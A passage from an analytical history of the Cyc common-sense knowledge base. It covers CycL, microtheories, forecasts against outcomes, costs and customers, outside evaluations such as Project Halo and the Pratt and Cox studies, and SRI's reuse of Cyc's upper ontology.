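Cyc's first entries were frames, which are forms with slots to fill in. The frame for coke had slots for its colour, hardness and ingredients. Even "grebes have small wings" was awkward in this format. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds, or with the grebe's own body, so the team defined six kinds of slot to distinguish such meanings.

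Other sentences did not fit at all. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, while a slot relates two. Lenat also lists sentences about what somebody believes, about everyone at once, and about other assertions. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic. Part of the Vermont tree program would look roughly like this in CycL:

`(isa Tree14 Maple)`

`(genls Maple Tree)`

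`(implies (and (isa ?X Tree) (bareInJuly ?X)) (dead ?X))`

The first line classifies tree 14 as a maple, and the second makes every maple a tree. The third is the rule about bare trees, with ?X standing for anything. CycL also treats events as things. To record that John gave Mary a book, an author creates an entry for that act of giving and links John, Mary and the book to it in separate assertions. Somebody can later add that the giving happened in August without redefining "give".

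Most everyday assertions have exceptions, so the team at first gave each one a number for its certainty, as in MYCIN. But nobody knows whether the number for "you can see people's noses" should be 0.99982 or 0.9997. Builders of expert systems were already adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another. Because any two numbers can be compared, a number chosen to settle a conflict between two rules about birds also ranks them against every rule about cars. Lenat considered this unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

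Cyc's developers kept numerical likelihoods only where they had real statistics. Most assertions became true by default, meaning the program relies on them unless it finds evidence against them. Where relative likelihood matters, a developer can add a statement that one assertion is less likely to hold than another.

Defaults can support opposite conclusions, so the inference engine collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. Suppose one default is that a tree bare in July is dead, and another is that a tree stripped by caterpillars this summer is alive. Both apply to a maple that caterpillars have stripped bare by July. If someone has entered that the caterpillar rule is more reliable, the program concludes that the maple is alive. Without a caterpillar rule, the program has no argument that the maple is alive and marks it for felling, as the original Vermont program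 did.

### Microtheories

Early Cyc kept all its assertions in one pool, so each had to be true everywhere, and its author had to remove every dependence on circumstances before entering it. This became impractical, so the team divided the pool into microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that share assumptions. An assertion needs to be consistent only with the others in its microtheory.

Suppose the tree program goes to Melbourne and somebody divides its knowledge into three microtheories:

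- **Trees in general:** a maple is a tree, and a tree that is bare in summer is dead.
- **Vermont:** July is a summer month.
- **Melbourne:** July is a winter month.

If all the assertions were in a single pool, July would be both summer and winter. Adding the assertion that no month is both would create a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Keeping the two assertions about July in separate microtheories avoids this. The Vermont and Melbourne microtheories both inherit the general assertions, so nobody has to enter the facts about maples twice. If a maple is bare in July, the program concludes in the Vermont microtheory that it is dead. It does not conclude this in the Melbourne microtheory, because July is winter there and the rule does not apply.

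An author can also move an assertion from one microtheory to another, but must add any assumptions the second lacks. For example, "you can usually see people's noses" comes from a context with adequate light. In a microtheory about total darkness, it becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses", which does not contradict that microtheory's assertion that you cannot see anything.

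This improves on MYCIN's rules, each of which would have had to repeat such conditions. But somebody still has to notice the condition and write it down, and the Vermont employee who never thought about the southern hemisphere would not have created a Melbourne microtheory.

Each question also needs a context. If the user asks about a Melbourne maple in the Vermont microtheory, the program will give the wrong answer, and in the general one, which contains nothing about July, it will give none. Neither the Vermont nor the Melbourne microtheory fits a tree in Singapore, which has no winter. Choosing among three microtheories is easy, but Cyc had hundreds of lasting ones by 1995 and more than 20,000 by 2010, some of them fifty levels down in the hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, quoted by Liu, studied the research edition of Cyc and wrote that a trained ontologist could easily need several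 minutes to choose the right one.

### A thousand ways to reason

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, suggests that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. CycL made that search harder. A general theorem prover tries to combine any assertions that might lead to an answer, and with a million assertions there are far too many combinations to try.

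The team therefore separated the system's knowledge from its reasoning methods. People write assertions in CycL, and the system translates them into forms that suit particular reasoning modules. One kind of module handles only categories that exclude one another. To check whether tree 14, a maple, is a fish, it goes up the hierarchy from maple to tree to plant, finds that nothing is both a plant and a fish, and returns no without using any other rule. The modules post their results in a shared workspace, where other modules can use them.

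Lenat counted two such forms of representation in Cyc in 1986, 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022, each with its own module. The most general prover was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010.

Lenat acknowledged that Cyc gave up completeness. It may fail to find a conclusion that follows from assertions in its knowledge base because no module takes the necessary steps. Nobody can find this gap in coverage by inspecting the entries. When a query ran out of time, the developers would ask a human expert for the shortcut they used on such problems and add it to Cyc, much as the Stanford group had done with MYCIN's rules.

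### When Cyc would start to read

Lenat expected learning from text to replace hand entry eventually, but thought a program needed some hand-entered knowledge first. A reader knows that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen", because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program without this knowledge misreads the sentence, so it cannot learn about boxes and pens from books.

Lenat called entering the first knowledge by hand "priming the pump." Once the knowledge base was large enough, Cyc was meant to read, ask people about what it could not work out, and later run its own experiments. The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The 1985 and 1995 forecasts are from the project's own papers, and the others are from reports and interviews that Liu cites.

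| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles entered from 1988 to 1993 | By 1990 the team was concentrating on what the articles assume |
| 1990 | A base large enough for Cyc to learn by reading, by 1995 | About a million hand-written assertions in 1995 |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995 | 1.5 million in 2001 |
| 1995 | High hopes for learning and language understanding within ten years | In 2006, about half of the sentences that a Cycorp system translated from English into CycL were correct |
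| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help | About 15 million in 2015 |

The number of assertions Cyc was expected to need before it could begin reading also changed. By Liu's account, the team estimated in 1990 that its million assertions made up 0.1 per cent of common sense and thought it needed 10 to 50 per cent, which would be at least 100 million assertions. The figure reported in 1991 was 10 million, and in 1995 Lenat described a million as the critical mass. Without a fixed threshold, failure at any particular size could not show that the hypothesis was wrong.

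In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done and said most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge. People were still checking every new assertion by hand in 2023, according to Lenat's last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus. They checked whether each one was true by default, whether it was general enough, and which microtheory it belonged in.

### Thirty million assertions

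Liu estimates that the whole project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced about 30 million assertions. The time and cost figures are consistent, since they work out to $100,000 per person-year. Some of Liu's other figures differ from those in the papers and need correcting.

Liu writes that the first two phases of the work were estimated in 1985 to take 150 person-years, but Lenat and colleagues gave that figure for the data enterers alone, who would have about 30,000 mostly one-paragraph articles to enter at a paragraph a day. They warned that their own part, which included half of the common sense, would go much more slowly. Liu also writes that the team spent 100 person-years re-entering a million assertions in the new language, but in the 1995 report that figure covers all the work since 1984.

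The cost per assertion is harder to settle. Liu estimates $5 from 1990 to 2010 and $0.70 after 2015, but the totals give

$200 million / 30 million = $6.67,

which is more than either. All three figures can be right only if the remaining years were extraordinarily expensive.

Lenat later estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to get the knowledge from people and test it. At that pace, 30 million rules would take 40 million hours, or 20,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each, ten times the effort Cycorp reported. Most of the 30 million must therefore be simpler facts, or entries that people could add in bulk. The phrase "30 million rules" in the summary of Liu's essay is misleading.

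The totals allow a rough check on whether Cyc ever began to learn from text. If it had, the number of assertions added per person-year should have risen many times over. By 1995 the project had produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year. After that it added 29 million in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year, a rise of one half. Much of the later work went into customers' projects, so the comparison understates how fast people could enter knowledge, but only a very large correction would produce the increase Lenat expected.

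Lenat warned against reading much into the number of assertions. Cyc held about a thousand occupations in 1995. Instead of a million assertions like "surgeons are rarely masons", it used one general assertion that occupations are usually unrelated and a thousand like "surgeons are doctors". Entering the million would have doubled the size of Cyc without adding any information.

### Customers

The consortium in Austin paid for the first ten years. In January 1995 the group became a company, Cycorp, and had to find customers. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million, including $25 million from the military. Lenat said in 2005 that government agencies supplied about half the company's revenue, and that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

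Cyc's known commercial customers include the search engine Lycos, which used it until 2001 to work out which meaning of a search term a user intended. The drug company Glaxo used Cyc to manage a thesaurus of medical terms, and Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems. Liu found detailed accounts of only two applications.

One was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for American intelligence between 2004 and 2008. It had over 200,000 assertions about more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Intelligence specialists with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour through forms. This was far faster than Cyc's own staff could write rules, because most of the assertions were simple facts, such as the year a group was founded.

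The other was at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors needed to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system suggested pieces of CycL that might match the doctor's words, and the doctor picked the right ones. The system then combined them into a query and showed the reasoning behind each result. So the doctor resolved ambiguities that common sense was meant to resolve. The work also needed a new interface and, by Lenat's later count, about 120,000 new assertions.

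Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc, was also developing a personal assistant and talking to banks in 2016. Liu argues that all of Cyc's known applications are of kinds that ordinary database and expert-system companies also sell. Even so, Cycorp employed between 50 and 200 people, and Lenat said it had always been profitable and had never borrowed.

### OpenCyc and Cycorp after Lenat

In 2001 Cycorp began giving away part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc. It contained mainly the most general concepts, called the upper ontology, and some of the levels below them. Lenat planned to make the rest public after a delay of two years or more, and hoped that volunteers would add millions of assertions. A fuller edition, ResearchCyc, was available for research only.

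The last version of OpenCyc came out in 2012, and Cycorp withdrew it in 2017. The company said that the fragments had diverged and that people were mistaking OpenCyc for Cyc. It withdrew ResearchCyc in about 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 it had also taken down most of its public documentation. Liu connects this with the turn to commercial customers. The dates fit, but Cycorp never gave that reason.

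In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding language. They hoped that such models could translate English into CycL, and that Cyc could then check the models' reasoning and supply what they lacked.

Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses in 2025. The company did not reply when Liu wrote to ask who now led it, how large the knowledge base was, whether the work with hospitals continued and whether anyone had run Cyc on public benchmarks.

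## How Cyc performed when outsiders tested it

Liu found no public benchmark on which Cyc had competed. Outsiders did examine it a few times, once with a real exam that had unseen questions and independent markers. Vulcan Inc., which managed the investments of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, began this exam in 2002 as the pilot of Project Halo. Vulcan's long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge, teach students and assist researchers. It used the pilot to find out how much existing technology could do.

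### Seventy pages of chemistry

Vulcan hired one team from Cycorp, one from the German software company Ontoprise, and a third led by SRI International, a research institute in California, with help from Boeing and the University of Texas. Each team had four months to encode the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, which covered the quantities of substances in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan picked these pages because they required no reasoning about diagrams or uncertainty. It chose four months so that the teams could encode most of the material but not rebuild their software around it.

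The teams also received 50 sample questions. After four months they handed over their systems, and Vulcan locked them away on identical servers before releasing an exam of 100 new questions. It had modelled the questions on Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, an exam that American high-school students take to earn college credit. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language, so the systems did not have to read English, and a committee checked that the translations added no hints. Three chemistry professors then marked the answer and the explanation separately for each of the exam's 168 parts.

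The teams started with very different amounts of knowledge. Ontoprise had none, and wrote a knowledge base with 41 concepts and 345 rules for answering questions. SRI had a library of general concepts, including units of measurement and the conversions between them. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, who built the SRI system, estimate in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (2004) that 10 to 20 per cent of their final knowledge base was reused. Cycorp took 6,000 concepts from OpenCyc and 8,000 from the full Cyc, many of them for producing explanations in English, and wrote only 1,000 new ones. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others.

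The teams also encoded the material differently. Ontoprise first encoded what the textbook stated, but its system could then answer only about 30 per cent of the sample questions. It revised the knowledge base until the system could answer about 70 per cent. SRI started with the sample questions, worked out what knowledge they required, and then looked for more questions in past exams. Cycorp started with the textbook's general principles to avoid fitting its knowledge base too closely to the sample questions. This was a sensible precaution against brittleness, but the team had to rework much of the material once it turned to the questions.

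### The scores

| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, whole exam | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Explanations, whole exam | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Answers, multiple choice only | 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| Running time in the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | over 12 hours |
| Running time after later improvements | under 40 minutes | 9 minutes | about 27 hours |

These were good results for the field. Vulcan had privately set a high standard to expose weaknesses, and all three systems did better than it expected. Barker and colleagues equate SRI's 49 per cent with a 3 on the five-point AP scale, which many universities accept for credit and which is slightly above the average student's 2.82. But students have to read the questions themselves and know the whole syllabus, not just 70 pages of it.

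Cyc came last, but its total slightly understates what it could do. On the 25 detailed-answer questions, which were mostly calculations and made up 80 of the 168 parts, it did slightly better than the other two systems. It fell behind on the 50 multiple-choice questions, partly because of how it answered them. Cyc first tried to prove one of the five options right, and if it could not, it tried to prove options wrong. Sometimes two or more options remained, and it gave them all as its answer, which the professors marked as zero. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so picking one of the remaining options at random would have earned some marks. The other teams decided in advance, for each question, whether their systems should prove the right answer or eliminate the wrong ones.

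A rough calculation shows how much this could have mattered. Cycorp's total was about 62 points out of 168, of which some 26 came from multiple choice. If it had matched the others' 35 points there, its total would have been

(62 + 9) / 168 = 42 per cent.

That is close to Ontoprise's 44 per cent but well short of SRI's 49. At best, then, Cyc, with its thousands of existing concepts, would have matched Ontoprise's system, which was written from scratch in four months.

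The explanation scores need a similar allowance. SRI and Ontoprise wrote English templates by hand for the rules they considered important, whereas Cyc could put any step of its reasoning into English automatically. Cyc explained every answer it got right, and the professors rarely found mistakes in the explanations. But it spelled out every step of the arithmetic, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. One marker called the calculations "correct but once again buried".

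Cyc's running times are harder to excuse. A memory fault crashed the server during its run, so Vulcan restarted the system and let it continue until time ran out. All three teams then improved their software and ran the exam again. The other two systems became many times faster, but Cyc took about 27 hours, partly because of the size of its knowledge base.

### Questions beyond the syllabus

The remaining 25 questions were free-form and had 38 parts in total. They tested comprehension more than calculation and went somewhat beyond the 70 pages. One asked why ordinary tap water conducts electricity well when pure water does not. Tap water contains dissolved salts, whose ions carry the current. A program could hold every rule about ions in the chapter and still fail this question because nobody had told it that tap water contains salts.

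The free-form questions were the closest anyone came to testing Lenat's hypothesis in public. If general knowledge takes over where specialist knowledge ends, the score of a system with a lot of general knowledge should fall the least on questions outside the syllabus. Vulcan included these questions partly to see whether the extra knowledge available to SRI and Cycorp would help. SRI's score fell from 70 per cent on multiple choice to 35 per cent on the free-form questions, but it was still clearly the best of the three. The organisers were surprised that Cyc did not do better.

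Cyc must have scored very low on the free-form part. If its slight lead on the detailed answers held on average across the three markers, Cyc earned at least 33 of its 62 points there and about 26 on multiple choice. That leaves at most about 3 points for the free-form part, where SRI earned 13.

However, SRI also had the advantage of four chemists, who worked with its engineers and condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws. The engineers at Cycorp and Ontoprise had to learn the chemistry themselves, and both teams later said they would use chemists if they did it again. SRI's own library also consisted of general knowledge, though much less than Cyc had, and some of the free-form questions required reasoning about chemists' methods and little or no common sense. The result therefore shows that having far more general knowledge brought Cyc no visible benefit on the questions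 where it should have helped most, but not that general knowledge is useless.

This may be because, as the organisers suggested, Cyc contained useful knowledge that the Cycorp team could not apply. If so, adding entries would not fix the problem, as it would a gap in coverage. But Cycorp's engineers knew the system better than any customer could, so a customer is unlikely to have done better in the same four months. The project also raised doubt about whether Cyc could grow through such work, because when the organisers reported the results, Cycorp had not yet shown that it could merge the new chemistry knowledge into the full Cyc.

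### Where the lost marks went

Before the exam, the teams listed the ways such systems fail. Afterwards they tried to assign every lost mark to a type of failure on the list. *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* (Friedland, Allen et al., 2004) presents this taxonomy as a common standard for comparing systems, since people had previously tended to assume the reasons for failure. It also reports that the categories needed to be finer and more precise.

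Three problems affected all the systems. Their explanations were poor, and nobody could predict how much a system would slow down as its builders made its language more expressive. The systems also contained modelling errors, where someone had entered the wrong knowledge, overlooked an assumption, or stated something too generally or too specifically.

Barker and colleagues describe modelling errors in their own system. Their engineers had entered that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist knows is false. They had also assumed that a question requiring an ionic equation must be about chemicals in solution. That assumption held in every case they considered, but the exam asked about a chemical heated to 300°C. This is the same kind of failure as the measles diagnosis for the Chevrolet, on a smaller scale.

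All three systems failed badly on a question about phenol, a very weak acid. It gives an equilibrium constant of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a concentration of 10⁻⁵ moles per litre, and asks for the pH. The usual formula for a weak acid takes the square root of the product of these two numbers to get the concentration of hydrogen ions:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH = 7.4.

A pH above 7 means the solution is alkaline, which is impossible for an acid dissolved in pure water. The rest of the question is whether the value is acceptable and, if not, what went wrong. The formula leaves out the hydrogen ions that water supplies, about 10⁻⁷ moles per litre. This omission barely changes the result when the acid supplies far more, as it does in most textbook problems, but here the acid supplies less. Including the water gives a pH just below 7.

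To answer the question, a system has to detect that a result is absurd and look for the condition under which its formula fails. Lenat and colleagues described this ability in 1985, when they proposed that Cyc should work out how a doctor's question might fail. In this test, Cyc scored no better on it than the other two systems. All three also failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and the 3 in 3HNO₃. Barker and colleagues write that their system represented the two as different concepts but could not reason about the difference.

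### AURA and the people who knew the subject

Encoding the textbook cost each team about $10,000 a page, or some $700,000 in total. SRI's work took 28 person-months, or about eight working days a page. Vulcan considered this far too expensive for a Digital Aristotle. Many of the errors had come from engineers who did not understand chemistry, so Vulcan spent the next phase of the project on tools that let scientists enter knowledge themselves.

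*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes AURA, the system SRI then built with its partners from the pilot. A biologist using AURA draws a diagram, for example linking "cell" to "ribosome" with the relation "has part", and the program converts it into logic. The biologist starts from a library of general concepts, such as "attach" and "physical object", which engineers maintain. Someone else then asks questions in simplified English. Training took 20 hours for people entering knowledge and four for people asking questions.

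The evaluation in 2008 and 2009 covered 44 pages of biology, 67 of chemistry and 78 of physics. For each subject, an expert who had worked with the AURA team for many months wrote a knowledge base and tested it against a set of reference questions. Each knowledge base answered between 70 and 80 per cent of these questions correctly. On new questions from experienced teachers, the scores fell to 47 per cent in biology, 36 in physics and 18 in chemistry. Gunning and colleagues attribute the drop in chemistry partly to the expert's tuning of the knowledge base to the reference questions. Some new questions also required step-by-step procedures, which AURA could not store.

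The new questions were about the same pages of the same textbooks, but the knowledge bases still lost between a third and three quarters of their accuracy, and the general library did not prevent this.

Two further experiments in biology suggest that more time and teamwork helped. After 120 hours of entering knowledge, a newcomer scored 21 per cent on a selection of new questions that suited AURA's abilities. After another 180 hours, the same person scored 60 per cent. In the second experiment, three biologists at a company in India encoded the same pages as a team, after training from colleagues who had learned the system from SRI. Their knowledge base answered 75 per cent of all the new questions, compared with 47 per cent for SRI's expert. The team spent roughly 360 hours on it, about as long as three newcomers combined, while SRI's expert spent about 600.

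This result comes from one team working on one subject, and Gunning and colleagues warn that the conditions differed too much for a strict comparison. Still, the improvement came from people who knew biology and discussed it with one another, and it didn't require a large store of common-sense knowledge. The work took 360 hours for 44 pages, or about one working day per page. The pilot's figure of eight days is for different material and includes time spent designing the system's chemistry and explanations, so AURA probably saved less time than the two figures suggest.

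AURA's scores also overstate what it could do unaided. The people asking questions knew the correct answers, could rephrase a question until the program could interpret it, and entered the information in diagrams by hand. Later systems that learned from text passed school science exams without anyone entering the facts.

### Bread, hunger and the colour of the sky

The Halo exam could test common sense only through chemistry. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, had tested Cyc's common sense directly in 1994, when he visited the Cyc group and questioned the system in a short session. The table lists his findings as given in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), a mailing-list post in which the programmer Hal Finney summarised Pratt's report.

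| Subject | What Cyc had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Bread is a food | Bread is not a drink |
| Hunger | Lack of food causes hunger; people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| Planets | Their sizes relative to one another | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth | It has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt brought a list of prepared questions, but they were so far beyond what Cyc could do that the session hardly got to them. Years later he told Stanford Magazine (*Wise Up, Dumb Machine*, 2002) that Cyc knew soup came in eight-ounce quantities but not that "you die without food". This fits the second row, because Cyc had one fact about lack of food and another about death, but nothing that led from the first to the second.

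Cyc lacked the entry about bread because it had no general assertion that food and drink normally exclude each other. That one assertion would have settled the question for bread and thousands of other foods.

A short session with one visitor is weak evidence about how often such gaps occurred. Cyc also grew afterwards, from about half a million rules at the time of the visit to 1.4 million in 2001, according to Finney, who doubted that the increase would have changed Pratt's impression. Finney also thought it a bad sign that Cycorp had apparently not invited Pratt or anyone else back to see the progress.

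In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of difficult material to encode, then asked complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored more than all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict between this result and Pratt's less favorable findings. In the Pentagon test, Cycorp's engineers knew the subject and had the material in front of them, so Cyc mainly had to combine facts they had just entered. A separate study of questions about international crises measured how much of the necessary knowledge was already in Cyc.

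### ResearchCyc on twenty pairs of sentences

The next outside tester, Christopher Cox at Stanford, had more time and better access. He wanted to know whether ResearchCyc could help a program determine if one sentence follows from another. For example, "Hepburn won four Oscars" follows from "Hepburn, a four-time Academy Award winner, died". The existing Stanford program took most of its knowledge of words from WordNet. For *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Cox (2005) selected 20 sentence pairs that this program had got wrong and that seemed to need only a small piece of common sense.

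Judging by Cox's notes on each pair, ResearchCyc would clearly have helped with two. It could connect "treat" with "assist", because it classed medical treatment as a kind of service and a service as a kind of help. It also contained the fact that "EU" stands for the European Union. For most of the other pairs, ResearchCyc lacked a word or a connection.

Some of the missing words are surprising for a 21-year-old system. ResearchCyc had no entry for "Oscar" or "Academy Award", and no baseball teams. It defined "pitcher" only as a jug. "Appoint" applied only to ambassadors, and "ignore" had no meaning attached to it. These are gaps in the lexicon, so Cyc might still have held some of the concepts.

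The missing connections are a more serious problem for Cyc. One pair required the inference that a man who was wounded by a bullet had been shot. ResearchCyc had a concept for shooting a weapon and another for incurring an injury, but Cox found no direct or indirect link between them. It could relate holding hostages to kidnapping only by classing both as crimes. Pratt had met the same problem with hunger and starvation eleven years earlier. The two most common relations in ResearchCyc, with about 288,000 assertions together, were the ones that build its hierarchy. A hierarchy can establish that shooting is an action without recording what it does to people.

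The twenty examples were all chosen because another program had failed on them, so they cannot show how often Cyc would succeed on ordinary text. Cox also analysed the sentences with Stanford's software, after failing to get Cyc's own language tools to work in the early releases. But the selection should have favoured Cyc, because Cox left out pairs that looked too hard and kept those where one or two everyday facts would have been enough.

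### What a fair test would need

In his note *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a specialist in common-sense reasoning at New York University, wrote that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and turned to WordNet or Wikipedia when they needed knowledge about the world. Davis added that they had little evidence for this opinion. Cyc's customers had kept paying for decades and were presumably satisfied, although outsiders could not tell what they were satisfied with.

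Davis gives three reasons why Cyc is hard to evaluate. First, it has no particular task, so it is not obvious what to measure, as it would be with a translation program. Second, its assertions are presumably almost all true, so a test would have to measure completeness, which is especially hard for common sense. Third, outsiders find Cyc so hard to use that any serious test depends on Cycorp's help. An outsider who devised a set of problems without that help would not know which of them Cyc was meant to solve.

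Davis therefore asked Cycorp to begin by publishing more. He wanted many examples that Cyc could handle, with variations to show why irrelevant rules had not led it to wrong answers, and a full account of at least one subject that it covered well. He also suggested a task where Cyc ought to excel, such as rejecting impossible readings of a sentence in machine translation.

Davis proposes an outside test that would check, for each inference, whether Cyc contains the necessary knowledge. If it does, the test would establish whether the inference engine can reach the conclusion, or whether it lacks the method, runs out of time or selects a wrong answer. If the knowledge is missing, the test would establish how long an experienced Cyc engineer would take to add it without spoiling other answers, and how long an outsider would take. The Halo scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities.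 The test problems would come from sources including short stories, existing collections of common-sense puzzles, and subjects in which Cycorp considered Cyc strong.

Halo's three teams differed in their software, methods and access to chemists, as well as in how much general knowledge they started with. In a cleaner experiment, the same engineers and subject experts would add the same new material to two copies of Cyc, one complete and one stripped of everything except its most general concepts. People who had seen neither copy would write the questions and mark in advance which ones needed common sense. The difference between the two copies' scores on those questions would measure how much the removed knowledge contributed.

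An outside evaluation would not have been very expensive. Davis estimated that it would take four or five experts several months each over a couple of years, and perhaps the same number of part-time advisers. Cycorp would have had to contribute about two months of one employee's time.

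## Reusing a knowledge base in a new project, step by step

Davis wanted to time outsiders as they added knowledge to Cyc. Almost twenty years earlier, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid outside engineers to build on part of Cyc in its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1997 to 1999. One group published an account of every step. Most projects at the time wrote a knowledge base from scratch and threw it away at the end, and DARPA hoped engineers would work faster if they started from an existing one.

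### Questions about a crisis in the Gulf

One of the programme's tests was a fictional crisis in which fighting between Iran and Saudi Arabia leads to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The systems had to answer questions that an intelligence analyst might ask, such as what risks Iran would run by attacking targets in Saudi Arabia. The organisers made the questions by filling in blanks in templates. The teams knew the templates in advance, but each template could produce too many questions for them to prepare every answer individually.

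Two companies, Teknowledge and SAIC, led the competing teams. Teknowledge's team used the full Cyc, while SRI, a member of SAIC's team, started from Cyc's upper ontology of about 3,000 terms. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) divides SRI's work into five steps: translation, comprehension, slicing, reformulation and merging.

### Translation and comprehension

SRI's software could not read Cycorp's file format, so SRI and a Stanford laboratory wrote a translator that converted the upper ontology into KIF, a standard notation for exchanging knowledge. Much of the translation involved matching names. For example, Cyc's `genls` became `subclass-of`, and `performedBy` became `performed-by` because the new version did not distinguish capital letters.

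Translation was easy and took only a small part of the project's time, because the upper ontology contained little except concepts, relations and the hierarchy. The translator did not have to handle rules, which can use constructions that the receiving language lacks.

Comprehension means learning what an ontology contains and why its authors arranged it as they did. SRI's engineers explored the hierarchy with a graphical editor. They returned to it throughout the project, because each time they needed a concept they had to check whether Cyc already had it and, if not, work out where to add it. Cycorp had also supplied extensive documentation, including a glossary arranged by subject and a search tool for finding the Cyc concepts that matched English words in WordNet.

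This step becomes harder as the knowledge base grows. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran found in 2010 that choosing a microtheory in ResearchCyc could take several minutes. At three minutes a choice, someone adding a hundred assertions on unrelated subjects would spend five hours deciding where to put them. A hundred assertions on one subject would need only one or two choices, so choosing takes longest for scattered everyday knowledge, which was Cyc's speciality.

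People who already know the knowledge base avoid most of this work. Former Cycorp engineer foxvog found Cyc very reusable (*The Best Reuse comes from Use*, 2023), but had designed large parts of its middle level and some of its upper ontology between 1996 and 2003.

### Slicing

SRI wanted only part of the upper ontology. Many of its terms had nothing to do with the crisis, some features might not work with SRI's inference engine, and the engineers disagreed with some of Cycorp's design decisions. They listed the terms they needed, which they called the seed, and used a program to extract the part of the ontology relevant to those terms.

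Suppose an ontology has the concepts maple, oak, tree, plant and person. Maples and oaks are trees, and trees are plants. Its one relation, "planted by", links a plant to a person. A project about who planted the town's maples would have "maple" and "planted by" as its seed.

1. It puts the seed into the slice.
2. For each relation in the slice, it adds the kinds of thing that the relation can link. "Planted by" brings in plant and person.
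3. For each concept in the slice, it adds whatever is directly above it in the hierarchy. Maple brings in tree.
4. It adds any facts about the terms in the slice, along with the concepts those facts mention. This example has none.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing new turns up. Plant is above tree but is already in the slice, so the program stops.

The slice contains everything except oak. The program only moves up the hierarchy, so a closely related concept stays out unless somebody adds it to the seed. SRI's engineers revised their seed during the project and found that extracting a new slice every six months was enough.

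Chaudhri and colleagues state as a theorem that a slice made in this way supports every inference about the seed that the full ontology supports. They also describe a stricter version that removes intermediate concepts that have no facts or relations of their own. In the example, nothing is specifically about trees, so this version would drop "tree" and put "maple" directly under "plant". They included the stricter version mainly to argue that engineers can reuse an ontology without agreeing with all of it, since they never see the parts the program cuts away.

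These guarantees cover the hierarchy, the limits on what each relation can link, and simple facts, but not rules. If the ontology also included the Vermont rule about bare trees, dropping "tree" would remove the link between that rule and the maples. The problem did not arise at SRI because the upper ontology contained no rules. Chaudhri and colleagues left the slicing of rules to future work.

The upper ontology had 16,434 statements. In the first year SRI took only the names and descriptions of the terms it wanted, and its first slice had 446 statements, or 3 per cent of the total. By the end of the project the slice had grown to 2,544 statements, or 15 per cent. SRI's final report, *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000), concluded that trying to reach agreement on the whole upper ontology would have been wasted effort.

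### Reformulation and merging

Reformulation changes how an ontology expresses something so that a particular inference engine can use it more easily. Cyc recorded that Sue is John's mother as a relation between two people, `(mother Sue John)`. SRI's inference engine, a theorem prover called SNARK, was good at working with equations, so the engineers turned such relations into functions:

Sue = mother(John).

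The engine can now replace "John's mother" with "Sue" in any other statement. The function also guarantees that John has exactly one mother, whereas the relation needs an extra assertion to limit the number.

The conversion was simple because there were no rules to rewrite, but it is safe only if the relation has a single value. For example, if an engineer turned "capital" into a function and somebody then entered both Pretoria and Cape Town for South Africa, which has three capitals, the engine could infer that they are the same city. The change may not have been worth making anyway, because equations sometimes shorten a proof and sometimes give the engine more possibilities to search. Chaudhri and colleagues wrote in their final report that the practical benefit for a knowledge base like theirs was still unclear.

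Merging combines knowledge bases written by different groups. In the first year, SRI and two Stanford groups each worked on part of the crisis problem, and one Stanford group then merged the three knowledge bases. All three used the same notation, but SRI still put significant effort into preparing its knowledge base and resolving conflicts.

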